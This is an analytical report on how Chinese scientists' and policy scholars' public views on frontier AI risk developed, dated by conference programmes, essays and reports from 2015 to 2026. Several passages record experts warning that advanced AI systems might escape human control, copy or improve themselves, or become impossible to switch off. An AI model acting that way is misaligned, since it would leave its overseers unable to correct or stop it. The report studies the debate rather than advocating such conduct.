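# Chinese expert views on frontier AI risk: why the subject was marginal before 2020 and how opinions later shifted

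## The claim, its terms and its setting

Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm could come from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, or from misuse, such as using a system to develop a weapon. Chinese scientists and policy scholars now debate this risk in public, and Chinese leaders mention it too. In his July 2026 keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held yearly in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI.

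Ten years earlier, by most accounts, hardly any leading Chinese expert said such things in public.

### Who makes the claim, and on what footing

The fullest version of the claim comes from *State of AI Safety in China*, a report of about 160 pages by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise formerly called Concordia Consulting. The report came out on October 23, 2023, according to issue 4 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The report's executive summary says that some leading Chinese experts voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. GPT-3, a large language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, drew more academics into the discussion. According to the summary, interest was still too limited for China's two top AI conferences, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) and the yearly conference of the Beijing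 Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, to hold dedicated sessions on the subject. Frontier AI risk became a common topic only in 2023, when several Chinese experts signed international open letters about it and the BAAI conference discussed it in depth.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives a later starting date. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he writes that concern began to surface in China's scientific elite around 2020. His evidence for this early phase is limited but good. It consists of remarks in public talks from about 2020 by Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and a 2021 paper on the dangers of human-level AI that Gao Wen of Peking University coauthored. Sheehan writes that extreme risks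 still remained a marginal subject until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give an earlier date. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, they say that worries about catastrophe have "percolated" among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s, at first within a small group of scientists.

All of the sources describe concern as low before 2020 and rising steeply in 2023. They disagree about when it began, partly because they date different things. Researchers can discuss worries in seminars and in private for years before anyone prominent voices them in public. But that doesn't fully justify Sheehan's date of "around 2020", because slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, already quote Zhou Zhihua, one of China's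 foremost machine-learning researchers, as saying that the arrival of strong AI would probably bring humanity's greatest survival crisis. "Around 2020" therefore works better as the date when such warnings multiplied than as the date of the first one. Sheehan's article and the 2025 paper are also not independent of each other, since Sheehan and Singer direct the same China programme at Carnegie, and Singer and colleagues thank Sheehan for comments on their drafts.

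Concordia AI has a stake in the matter. Its *AI Safety in China #1* describes the organisation's work as giving expert advice on AI safety, supporting AI safety communities in China and promoting international cooperation, and states that no government or political group funds it. In Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng, one of Concordia's leaders, introduced its research by recalling the "influential voices" who argued after ChatGPT's release that China does not care about AI risks. The report was partly a reply to them. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, shared it at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution.

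An organisation with those aims has reason to find a lot of concern in 2023. It has far less reason to play down concern in 2016, since early warnings from famous Chinese scientists would have strengthened its case. The claim about the early years therefore runs somewhat against the organisation's interest, which makes it slightly more credible, but only slightly, because a low starting point also makes the later rise look more impressive. The 2019 slides, which are probably Tse's own (the file carries his surname), include a heading to the effect that influential thinkers believe there is a potential existential risk. This is compatible with the later report, because influential thinkers can be exceptions, but a foreigner who saw only the slides would have formed a rather different picture of Chinese opinion.

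The executive summary doesn't give the number of experts who spoke, or the number who could have spoken but kept quiet. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by major technical and policy leaders in both countries. Such a collection can prove that warnings exist but can't show how rare they were, because it leaves out people who said nothing. Testing the claim requires material that wasn't selected for its warnings, such as whole conference programmes, general press coverage and surveys.

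### The vocabulary

The second edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) takes its scope from the British summit. It uses "frontier AI" to cover highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering, but not lethal autonomous weapons. One of its charts classes GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 as frontier models. The chart places GPT-3 just below that category and puts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, among the low-risk narrow systems.

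According to that chart, no general-purpose frontier model existed anywhere between 2016 and 2019. Experts who worried about such systems in those years were worrying about something nobody had built yet, and they used other terms for it.

The most common term was "strong AI" (强人工智能). It overlaps with artificial general intelligence, or AGI (通用人工智能), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The survey report *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) contrasts strong AI with the AI of its day, which mostly handled specific types of task. Before 2020, however, Chinese authors often also meant that the machine had a mind or consciousness of its own. A scientist from that period who calls strong AI a fantasy may only be denying that machines can be conscious, and may have no view on whether an unconscious one could escape human control. The Chinese term for AGI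 is also ambiguous, since it can mean simply "general AI". *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a section on which of the two names to use.

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person can accept one of these ideas without accepting the others. For example, a researcher can expect AGI within twenty years and see no existential risk in it, or think AGI is far off and still fear that terrorists will use a narrow AI model for biology.

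The claim cannot be refuted unless "mainstream" is defined too. A subject can reasonably be called mainstream if it has its own sessions at leading conferences and leading scientists regularly comment on it in public, even if they disagree. Sheehan reports that at WAIC in 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. A dispute of that kind at the country's biggest AI event is a sign that the subject is mainstream. By the first criterion, the turning point came in 2023. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reports that the BAAI conference that year was the first to devote a full day of speeches to the risks of AGI.

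Both parts of this test measure what experts said, not what they believed or what the Chinese state did. In its 2023 summary, Concordia found that expert discussion of frontier risk was common, but said that China was not using its considerable regulatory powers against such risks.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists separate. Concordia describes AI safety as protecting against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse. AI security means protecting the systems themselves from attack. The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both, and can also cover what Chinese regulators call content security, which means keeping politically sensitive material out of circulation.

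Senior Communist Party leaders have for years repeated a phrase that Sheehan translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The choice between "safe" and "secure" also changes the meaning of "controllable". With "safe", the phrase seems to express concern that humans could lose control of AI, whereas "secure" makes it about national power and whether China controls the technology it depends on. Sheehan thinks the context favours the national-security reading. The other reading would attribute worries about loss of control to Chinese leaders years before there is good evidence that they had them.

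Translators of documents from the period have used both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, renders a section heading in an official white paper on AI standards as "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". The title of DigiChina's *Online Symposium*, on a white paper from another official body, uses "AI Security", although that white paper also raises ethical and safety issues.

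The word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and the ambiguity still causes problems. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which Singer took as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of those companies had also contributed to official standards that use the word in a different sense. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models against at least 2,000 questions. This is strong evidence of how regulators use the word, and a good reason to distrust any pledge that doesn't name a specific danger. It is weaker evidence of what a scientist means when explicitly describing a machine that people cannot switch off. Sheehan and Concordia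 both write "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open, which is clumsy but acknowledges the ambiguity.

### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in Wuzhen, China |
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a national plan for AI |
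| September 2018 | Shanghai hosts the first WAIC |
| Autumn 2019 | BAAI, then a year old, holds its first conference |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

A weakness of the conference test is that few of the meetings took place before 2020. DigiChina's *Forum* counts the 2026 WAIC as the ninth, so only two had been held before 2020, and BAAI had held one conference. Whatever their programmes contain, three meetings are a small sample of Chinese opinion from 2016 to 2019. Neither event existed in 2016 or 2017, so the evidence for those years has to come from elsewhere.

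The first worried experts in Concordia's account appear in the year of AlphaGo's first great victory, and a second wave follows GPT-3. Concordia's chart puts both systems below the frontier, so their abilities could not have frightened anyone much. The timing is only weak evidence that they caused the worry, but if they did, it was by suggesting what might come next. GPT-3 also had an effect within China. *Trends in China's LLMs*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, notes how quickly Chinese developers exceeded GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. PanGu-α, for example, had 207 billion. From about 2021, a Chinese scientist who discussed the dangers of very large models was therefore discussing something that Chinese institutions were building.

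### Who counts as a leading expert

Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. In China, academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as they develop policy. Singer and colleagues likewise call academics the main conduits for policy ideas and single out Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trains much of the country's technical elite.

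To test Concordia's claim, this report therefore defines a leading expert as someone with high scientific standing or a recognised advisory role, and preferably both. Yao easily qualifies because he is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and graduates of the undergraduate class he created at Tsinghua have founded leading AI companies. Gao directs a major laboratory and sits on several high-level advisory bodies. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Zheng Nanning led one in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's WAIC. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, also qualifies, although he is not a computer scientist, because he chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance.

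Xue's committee provides the clearest example of how an idea may spread. In September 2021 it issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles for international AI rules, used nearly the same words in October 2023. Sheehan treats the later text as an echo of the earlier one. That is plausible, but similar wording can't prove that anyone in the leadership was persuaded, or that the two texts referred to the same danger.

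Experts can also move between companies and academia. The 2019 slides list Zhou Bowen as a vice-president of the online retailer JD.com. By July 2024 he was director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, and his opinions on safety carried different weight.

The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the circle of intellectuals whose commentary feeds into policy, and treats what they say as a clue to where policy might go. Their closeness to policymaking also limits what they can say. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A professor who didn't mention loss of control in 2018 may have thought the idea silly, never considered it, or decided that raising it would do him no good while the state was pushing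 AI as a national project.

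## What conference programmes show

A conference programme shows what the organisers thought was worth a session, but not what the speakers believed or said to each other informally. Still, if many leading Chinese scientists had seen loss of control as a pressing question in 2018, some organiser would probably have scheduled a session on it.

Companies, universities and other outside bodies run many of the forums at WAIC, so a subject needs a willing organiser as well as an audience to get a session. A missing session may only mean that no organisation had yet taken up the subject.

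Concordia AI wrote in its executive summary, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), that frontier AI risk was not yet common enough "to merit dedicated discussion" at WAIC or the BAAI conference. The word "dedicated" leaves open whether the subject came up in sessions on other topics. For 2016 and 2017, the evidence has to come from meetings other than these two flagship events.

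### Robots, Hawking and a panel on general AI

The Global Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Summit (CCF-GAIR), run by the China Computer Federation and the technology site Leiphone, opened on August 12, 2016, five months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. TMTPost's *An Age Of Ambition* (2016) describes talks by Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and Baidu about their laboratories, data and self-driving cars. Foreign guests spoke about swarms of small drones and a future in which everyone owns a robot. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford pointed out that AlphaGo didn't know it was playing a game. He thought it was too early to talk about a perfect blend of AI and human intelligence, and said the time for it might never come.

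Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher from Nanjing University, came closest to the subject of safety. He said that many learning systems match people in ordinary conditions but go badly wrong in extreme ones, and that developers should fix this before the technology spreads further. This concern is about reliability and has little to do with machines escaping control. The 2019 slides quote a separate warning from him about strong AI and human survival. He either came to that view after the summit or already held it and talked about something else there, and the agenda does not show which. TMTPost was writing about a growing market and had little reason to report a discussion of catastrophe, so the lack of one in its coverage is weak evidence that none took place.

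In late April 2017, the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing gave a prominent slot to a video address by the British physicist Stephen Hawking. He repeated a warning he had already given in Britain, that powerful AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. A large Chinese audience therefore heard the argument from one of the most famous scientists alive. But Hawking was neither Chinese nor an AI researcher, and GMIC was a business event about the mobile internet. The organisers may have invited him for his fame rather than out of interest in AI risk.

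The Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference (GAITC), held in Beijing less than a month later, on May 21 and 22, 2017, provides a better test. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's national society, co-hosted it. One panel discussed whether general AI would come from more deep learning on big data or from some other approach. If Chinese researchers had connected AGI with disaster, this was a natural place to mention it. The events site Huodongjia published a long edited transcript, *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017).

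The six panellists agreed that present methods weren't enough for AGI but disagreed about almost everything else to do with it. Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester in the United States thought deep learning could take a machine to the level of a five-year-old child. Chen Baoquan of Shandong University said that too much discussion of strong AI might waste everyone's time. Yan Shuicheng, who ran the AI institute of the security company 360, wanted industry to stick to narrow AI and leave the rest to universities. Huang Tiejun, who headed computer science at Peking University and later headed BAAI, was the most enthusiastic and called strong AI the ultimate goal of the field. He said he had realised in 2014 that it could be reached by copying the structure of biological neural networks in fine detail. He argued that a system built this way could become conscious and exceed human intelligence.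 He also complained that the agenda had mistranslated the Chinese term for AGI into English.

Danger came up only when the audience asked questions. One questioner asked what people would do once robot tutors and accountants surpassed them, and Zha Hongbin of Peking University replied that the next hundred years would not be as bleak as some imagined. A student asked in which fields AI would need consciousness. Liang Jia'en of the speech-technology company Unisound answered that current technology couldn't produce it, so there was no need to worry much yet. Luo said that AI shouldn't have consciousness unless people wanted it to wipe them out. The moderator then called for the last question, which was about swarm intelligence. The panel discussed *anquan* only in connection with computer viruses, the business of Yan's employer.

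Most of the panellists thought AGI was far off or badly defined, which gave them an obvious reason not to discuss its dangers. Huang believed people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves and thought this was the most worthwhile thing he could do with his life, yet he said nothing on stage about how anyone would control it. So disbelief in AGI can't explain all of the silence. A milder explanation is that the panel's question was technical and that Huang, by his own account, had far too little time to explain his ideas.

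### Musk and Ma in Shanghai

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, had the best-known discussion of the subject at a Chinese conference before 2020. They talked on stage for about 45 minutes on August 29, 2019, the opening day of the second WAIC.

Musk argued that people underestimate AI because they picture something like a clever human. He expected machines to surpass the cleverest person by a wide margin, and compared the gap to that between humans and chimpanzees. He suggested that humanity might be the small program that starts up a digital superintelligence. He also thought technology was advancing faster than people could understand it, and presented the brain implants his company Neuralink was developing as one way for humans to keep up.

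Ma said that he wasn't a technical person and wasn't afraid. He argued that humans had invented computers but no computer had ever invented a human. He thought that machines might be clever but people were wiser, and that people could never make something smarter than themselves. Musk flatly disagreed. Ma hoped that AI would cut the working week to about twelve hours, while Musk thought it would make most jobs pointless. Musk also wanted a settlement on Mars as insurance for civilisation, but Ma preferred to look after the Earth. They agreed that falling birth rates were a serious problem.

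The contrast between Musk's worry and Ma's dismissal is weak evidence of a wider difference between the two countries. Ma was a businessman with no technical training, and he does not qualify as a leading expert under the definition used here. Musk's views were also far from typical among American executives in 2019. Ma's confidence shows that a very prominent Chinese businessman felt comfortable dismissing the risk before an audience of officials and engineers, but it reveals little about what those engineers thought.

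The debate is evidence that the subject was not taboo at a state-backed event, at least when a foreigner raised it. Chinese ministries and the Shanghai government organised WAIC, and they gave Musk the opening day when his opinions on AI were already notorious. Whether the debate also counts against Concordia's claim depends on how strictly one reads "dedicated". Superintelligence took up a good part of the conversation, but the speakers were two celebrities who also discussed jobs, birth rates and Mars, so it was hardly a session on frontier risk.

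At the same conference, the internet company Tencent held a forum on "AI for Good". Tencent Cloud Developer's *2019 World AI Conference* (2019) lists five keynote speeches and a roundtable, covering applications in computer vision, robotics and language processing. The theme was ethical, but most of the content seems to have been about what the technology could do for people.

### Do ethics forums count?

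Ethics was a common subject at Chinese AI conferences in 2019. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had asked Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, to set up an ethics committee. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019), which the association reposted under the heading of that year's GAITC, Chen said that people's discomfort and even pessimism about AI should not be neglected. At the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin in May 2019, an afternoon forum covered "accompanying governance", technical innovation and the city's AI industry, according to the congress's *Thematic Forum* (2019). In November the Beijing Forum, a broad academic meeting, included a panel on "Humanity and Legal Governance in the Digital Era", as Peking University's *[Beijing Forum 2019] Preparing for the rise of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports.

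None of these titles mentions catastrophe. The first BAAI conference is harder to reconcile with Concordia's account. It opened in Beijing on October 31, 2019, ran for two days and had more than 1,500 participants. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a report on the website of the newspaper Global Times, names all nine specialist forums. Eight covered technical subjects such as chips, machine learning, brain science and autonomous driving. The ninth was called "AI ethics, *anquan* and governance" (人工智能伦理、安全与治理).

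A forum with safety/security in its title looks like a dedicated discussion of safety, so Concordia's statement is wrong if it means that BAAI had never held a session on AI safety. But the summary refers to frontier AI risks, and the forum's title doesn't show whether anyone there discussed losing control of a very capable system. The guests included the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, Danit Gal of a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, and Wendell Wallach, a machine ethics specialist who chaired a bioethics centre at Yale. The ethics forum would have suited these three best, although Huanqiu doesn't say which sessions they spoke in. Any of them could have raised long-term dangers, but they could equally have discussed privacy, bias and responsibility, which dominated AI ethics everywhere in 2019.

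The rest of the programme suggests that catastrophe was not a main concern. Huanqiu lists the ethics forum under hot topics in the industry's development, separately from the frontier questions of basic research. At the opening, Zhu Songchun, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a talk on the path to AGI, and five Chinese professors discussed what AI can and can't do. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told the audience that strong AI was still remote. He warned against underrating AI by assuming it would stay as it was, and against deifying it by treating its future abilities as if they already existed. People who made the second mistake, he said, expected strong AI soon and became afraid. He also called for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society.

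Li's remarks gave participants a fairly clear idea of which worries the government considered sensible, though he was speaking for a ministry and his remarks don't show what the scientists in the room thought. A researcher could discuss the social effects of present systems and sound responsible, but anyone who discussed strong AI as a danger risked sounding like the people the vice-minister had just described.

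### June 2020 and the question of Stuart Russell

The second BAAI conference took place online from June 21 to 24, 2020. A notice for one of its sessions, BAAI's *机器学习前沿* (2020), lists 19 forums, more than twice as many as the year before. The additions included reinforcement learning, AI for epidemic control and women in technology. Ethics still had only one forum, and its new name, "AI ethics, governance and sustainable development", no longer included the word *anquan*.

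Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* (2020), which survives as an automatically condensed English version of a Chinese announcement, mentions a closing session on "AI safety, privacy, and interpretability". If the condensed version is accurate, safety was on the agenda in some form. Listed alongside privacy and interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people), "safety" more likely refers to technical faults and attacks than to human extinction. This is a guess based only on the session's title, and a recording of the session could show that it is wrong.

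A talk by Stuart Russell would be a more serious counterexample. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the most prominent academics to argue that advanced AI could escape human control, and in the summer of 2020 he was lecturing on this around the world, mostly online. CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020), published by the Berkeley centre he leads, lists his noteworthy talks from late May to late September, and BAAI doesn't appear on it. The list does include a talk at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on June 16, five days before the BAAI conference began, but it was about lethal autonomous weapons. His August lecture, "How Not to Destroy the World With AI", was for a European conference in Spain.

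The centre listed only highlights, so Russell's absence from the list doesn't prove that he stayed away from BAAI. Even if he did speak there, one lecture by a foreign guest would repeat the pattern of Hawking and Musk, and Concordia could still say that the subject had no session of its own. A forum on his argument, with Chinese scientists responding, would contradict that, but neither BAAI's list nor Meituan's notice contains one.

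The year 2020 is a poor test because neither BAAI's June conference nor the third WAIC in July had much time to react to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced at the end of May. BAAI must already have planned most of its programme by then. People's Daily Online's *聚焦传承与发展 “前浪”“后浪”云端论剑全球人工智能未来* (2020) describes a WAIC forum where Gao Wen and the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum took questions from younger researchers about the next generation of talent and where the main battleground of AI would be.

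The 2021 and 2022 conferences would be the fairest test of the claim that GPT-3 prompted concern among academics but not among programme committees. For those years, as for the first WAIC in 2018, the evidence comes from Concordia's summary. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) adds only a little support. It describes BAAI 2023 as the first edition with a full day on AGI risk, so an earlier edition could have had a shorter session, and it relies on Concordia's report for much of its other information.

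Outside the two flagship events, WAIC and BAAI, Tsinghua University held an International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in 2021. The agenda, *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (Tsinghua University, 2021), lists Andrew Yao as an opening speaker alongside officials from the United Nations and a Chinese political advisory body. Yao had already begun to issue public warnings by then. The forum was devoted entirely to governance, and a study of only WAIC and BAAI would miss it.

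### From one forum to the plenary

The change in 2023 is much easier to document. On June 10 the BAAI conference held a full-day forum, "AI Safety and Alignment" (AI安全与对齐). Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why superintelligence might arrive earlier than he had expected and why people would struggle to control it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment research. Russell and Yao discussed how countries could cooperate before a race to build AGI began.

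Prominent foreign guests still did much of the speaking, as in 2017 and 2019, but this time Chinese scientists also spoke about the same danger. Huang Tiejun, now head of BAAI, said it would be hard for humans to control an entity more intelligent than themselves. He argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. Six years earlier, at GAITC, he had described such an entity only as something to build.

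Two weeks before the BAAI forum, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. His speech was mostly about the benefits of large models, but he also called for measures to prevent loss of control. In December the governance forum that Tsinghua had held in 2021 returned, with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as co-organiser. It now had a sub-forum on frontier AI safety and governance, chaired by Concordia AI (Concordia AI, 2023).

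WAIC was slower to take up the subject. In its 2023 summary, Concordia named BAAI and Zhongguancun, but not WAIC, as the places where in-depth discussion happened that year. In July 2024 WAIC included a dedicated event, the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Concordia AI (2024) describes its four themes as research, testing, guidance for developers and governments, and international cooperation. Gao Wen, who had taken questions about talent in 2020, discussed AGI risks ranging from technical flaws to deliberate misuse. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, listed loss of control and existential risk among his concerns and wanted 10 per cent of research spending to go to safety and security. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

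Although the forum was devoted to frontier risk, not all of its Chinese speakers treated extreme risks as the priority. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, pointed out the limits of governing AI by risk and wanted to distinguish immediate risks from uncertain future effects. She called China a "leading follower", which in her view meant that its rules should help the technology develop while making clear who is legally responsible for harm.

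WAIC's three main forums in 2024 covered global governance, industry and scientific frontiers. In July 2025, a first-day plenary session was called "Development and Safety". Concordia AI identifies it as the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that presents itself as the Chinese counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, organised the three-hour session. Yu Xiaohui, who leads a major state-affiliated think tank on information technology, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

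Concordia counted 16 forums on safety and governance at WAIC in 2025, up from 15 the year before. The 2025 conference had more than 100 smaller forums, so fewer than one in six covered these subjects. The count includes governance in general, so forums on catastrophic risk must have been rarer. At the main forum, Zheng Nanning, who had recently briefed the Politburo, warned that AI systems able to train themselves could become impossible for humans to predict or control, but he gave safety and governance one slide.

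The theme of the July 2026 WAIC, where Xi Jinping spoke, was AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended several smaller forums on how to govern agents and wrote about them for DigiChina. Participants asked whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from factory to scrapyard. These questions about control mostly concerned liability and supervision. A separate Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which lists Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen among the speakers.

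| Meeting | Most relevant item | Did catastrophic risk have its own session? |
|---|---|---|
| CCF-GAIR, August 2016 | Zhou Zhihua on reliability | None reported |
| GMIC Beijing, April 2017 | Hawking's video address | No, but part of a keynote |
| GAITC, May 2017 | Panel on the road to general AI | No, only passing remarks |
| WAIC, September 2018 | None identified | No, on Concordia's word |
| WAIC, August 2019 | Musk and Ma debate | No, one subject among several |
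| BAAI, October 2019 | Forum on ethics, *anquan* and governance | Not by title; content uncertain |
| BAAI, June 2020 | Forum on ethics, governance and sustainable development | Not by title; content uncertain |
| WAIC, July 2020 | Forum on talent and research trends | No, on Concordia's word |
| WAIC and BAAI, 2021 and 2022 | None identified | No, on Concordia's word |
| BAAI, June 2023 | "AI Safety and Alignment" | Yes, a full day |
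| WAIC, July 2023 | None identified | Unclear |
| WAIC, July 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Yes, a side forum |
| WAIC, July 2025 | "Development and Safety" | Yes, a plenary |
| WAIC, July 2026 | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | Yes, a side forum |

### Who put safety on the programme

The lower part of the table is harder to interpret because Concordia, which reported the arrival of frontier risk on the programme, had helped to put it there. Concordia co-hosted and moderated the BAAI forum of June 2023, chaired the sub-forum that December, and hosted the WAIC safety forums of 2024 and 2026. The sessions did happen, and BAAI had to agree to give up a full day of its conference. But one determined host can change a programme faster than experts change their minds, so the jump from no session in 2022 to a full day in 2023 probably exaggerates how quickly opinion moved.

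Chinese researchers who worried about AGI in 2018 had no comparable organisation to book a room, invite Hinton and find a moderator. The blank rows for the early years may therefore understate private concern as much as the later rows overstate it. They are still good evidence that concern wasn't widespread, because universities and scientific societies organised forums on almost every other aspect of AI, including its ethics.

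The 2025 plenary is stronger evidence than Concordia's own forums because another body organised it, and an official from China's main economic planning agency said on stage that institutions had set up that body with government support. Outside observers also noticed the subject at the 2026 conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) treat safety as one of the areas in which China's AI sector is adapting, along with hardware, open models, data and governance.

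## Scientists who dismissed the risk in print, 2015 to 2019

A few scientists wrote about machines overtaking people in these years, mainly to tell readers not to worry. Their texts are better evidence of opinion than a conference programme because they give reasons. Some of those reasons, if correct, would mean there is no danger, but most would only mean that it is further off.

### A column about junk science

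William Yang Wang (2015) wrote the earliest of these texts, a column published in the China Computer Federation's magazine in June 2015. Wang was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In the column's title, he asks whether "singularity theory" is a scientific theory about AI or junk science. The singularity is a supposed future moment when machines become more intelligent than people and upend human society.

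Wang was replying to a long blog post on the road to superintelligence, which the American writer Tim Urban had published in January 2015. A Chinese translation spread widely on the messaging app WeChat that February. Urban compares the arrival of a superintelligent machine to an almighty god coming down to Earth, and asks whether the god would be kind. According to Wang, many readers wanted to know whether humanity could now only wait to die. So the idea had reached a large Chinese audience a year before AlphaGo's victory in Seoul.

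Wang first tests the singularity against the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory and finds no mathematical statement, testable measure or repeatable experiment behind it. He traces the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would be possible within thirty years, and to Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book set the date at 2045. Wang says that mainstream AI research had never accepted the theory and that nobody was working on it.

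Much of the column is about Kurzweil himself. Wang searched the archive of AAAI, the international association for AI, and found no papers by Kurzweil. He disputes Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech technologies, and mentions that Kurzweil took 250 pills a day and sold expensive longevity supplements. He also lists eight tricks for selling junk science, starting with exploiting consumers' fear.

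Wang then asks whether current AI should make people fear for their safety, and answers that there is no need at all to worry. He writes that speech recognition often failed with children, old people and strong regional accents, that translation from Chinese and Arabic into English was still poor, and that deep learning had produced no breakthrough in reasoning, planning or robotics. He responds to the idea that robots will overtake or wipe out humans within ten years with a picture of a sign on which someone had printed a translation program's error message in place of the English text. He closes with a colleague's joke that nobody need be afraid, because the robots' batteries will run out in twenty minutes.

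Wang is right that nobody could test a forecast for 2045. But a danger doesn't have to be a scientific theory to be real. No theory gives the year of the next pandemic, and that is no reason to think there won't be one. His attack on Kurzweil also doesn't address other people's arguments, including those of Stuart Russell, who had all the academic credentials that Wang found missing. The evidence about speech and translation is the strongest part of the column, but it describes products on sale in 2015 and supports a forecast for about a decade at most.

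Wang says that AI scholars do care about society and that many study AI's effects on privacy, law, the economy and *anquan*. The three papers he cites are about privacy, legal opinions and phishing, so he seems to have used *anquan* to mean ordinary computer security rather than AI safety research in the later sense.

A doctoral student wrote the column, so it does not count as a leading expert's view under the definition used here. It matters mainly because it appeared in the national computing society's magazine, whose editors thought it a suitable answer to public alarm.

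### Zhu Song-Chun's crow

Zhu Song-Chun had much higher standing. In 2017, while a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, he wrote an essay of about 40,000 Chinese characters on the state of AI. It grew out of a lecture he gave on September 24 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

In the introduction, Zhu mocks what he calls "entertainment AI". He complains that a physicist who had studied black holes in the 1970s and never worked on AI was constantly brought out to predict the end of humanity. He also recalls a radio programme in which the presenters described two computers at Facebook inventing their own language and improving themselves within seconds, until a terrified programmer pulled the plug. Zhu compares this to a game in which players whisper a message down a line, distorting it more each time, and people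 frighten themselves with it when it comes back.

The physicist is almost certainly Stephen Hawking. In his address to GMIC that April, he had left the outcome open rather than predicting doom, though he spoke more starkly on other occasions.

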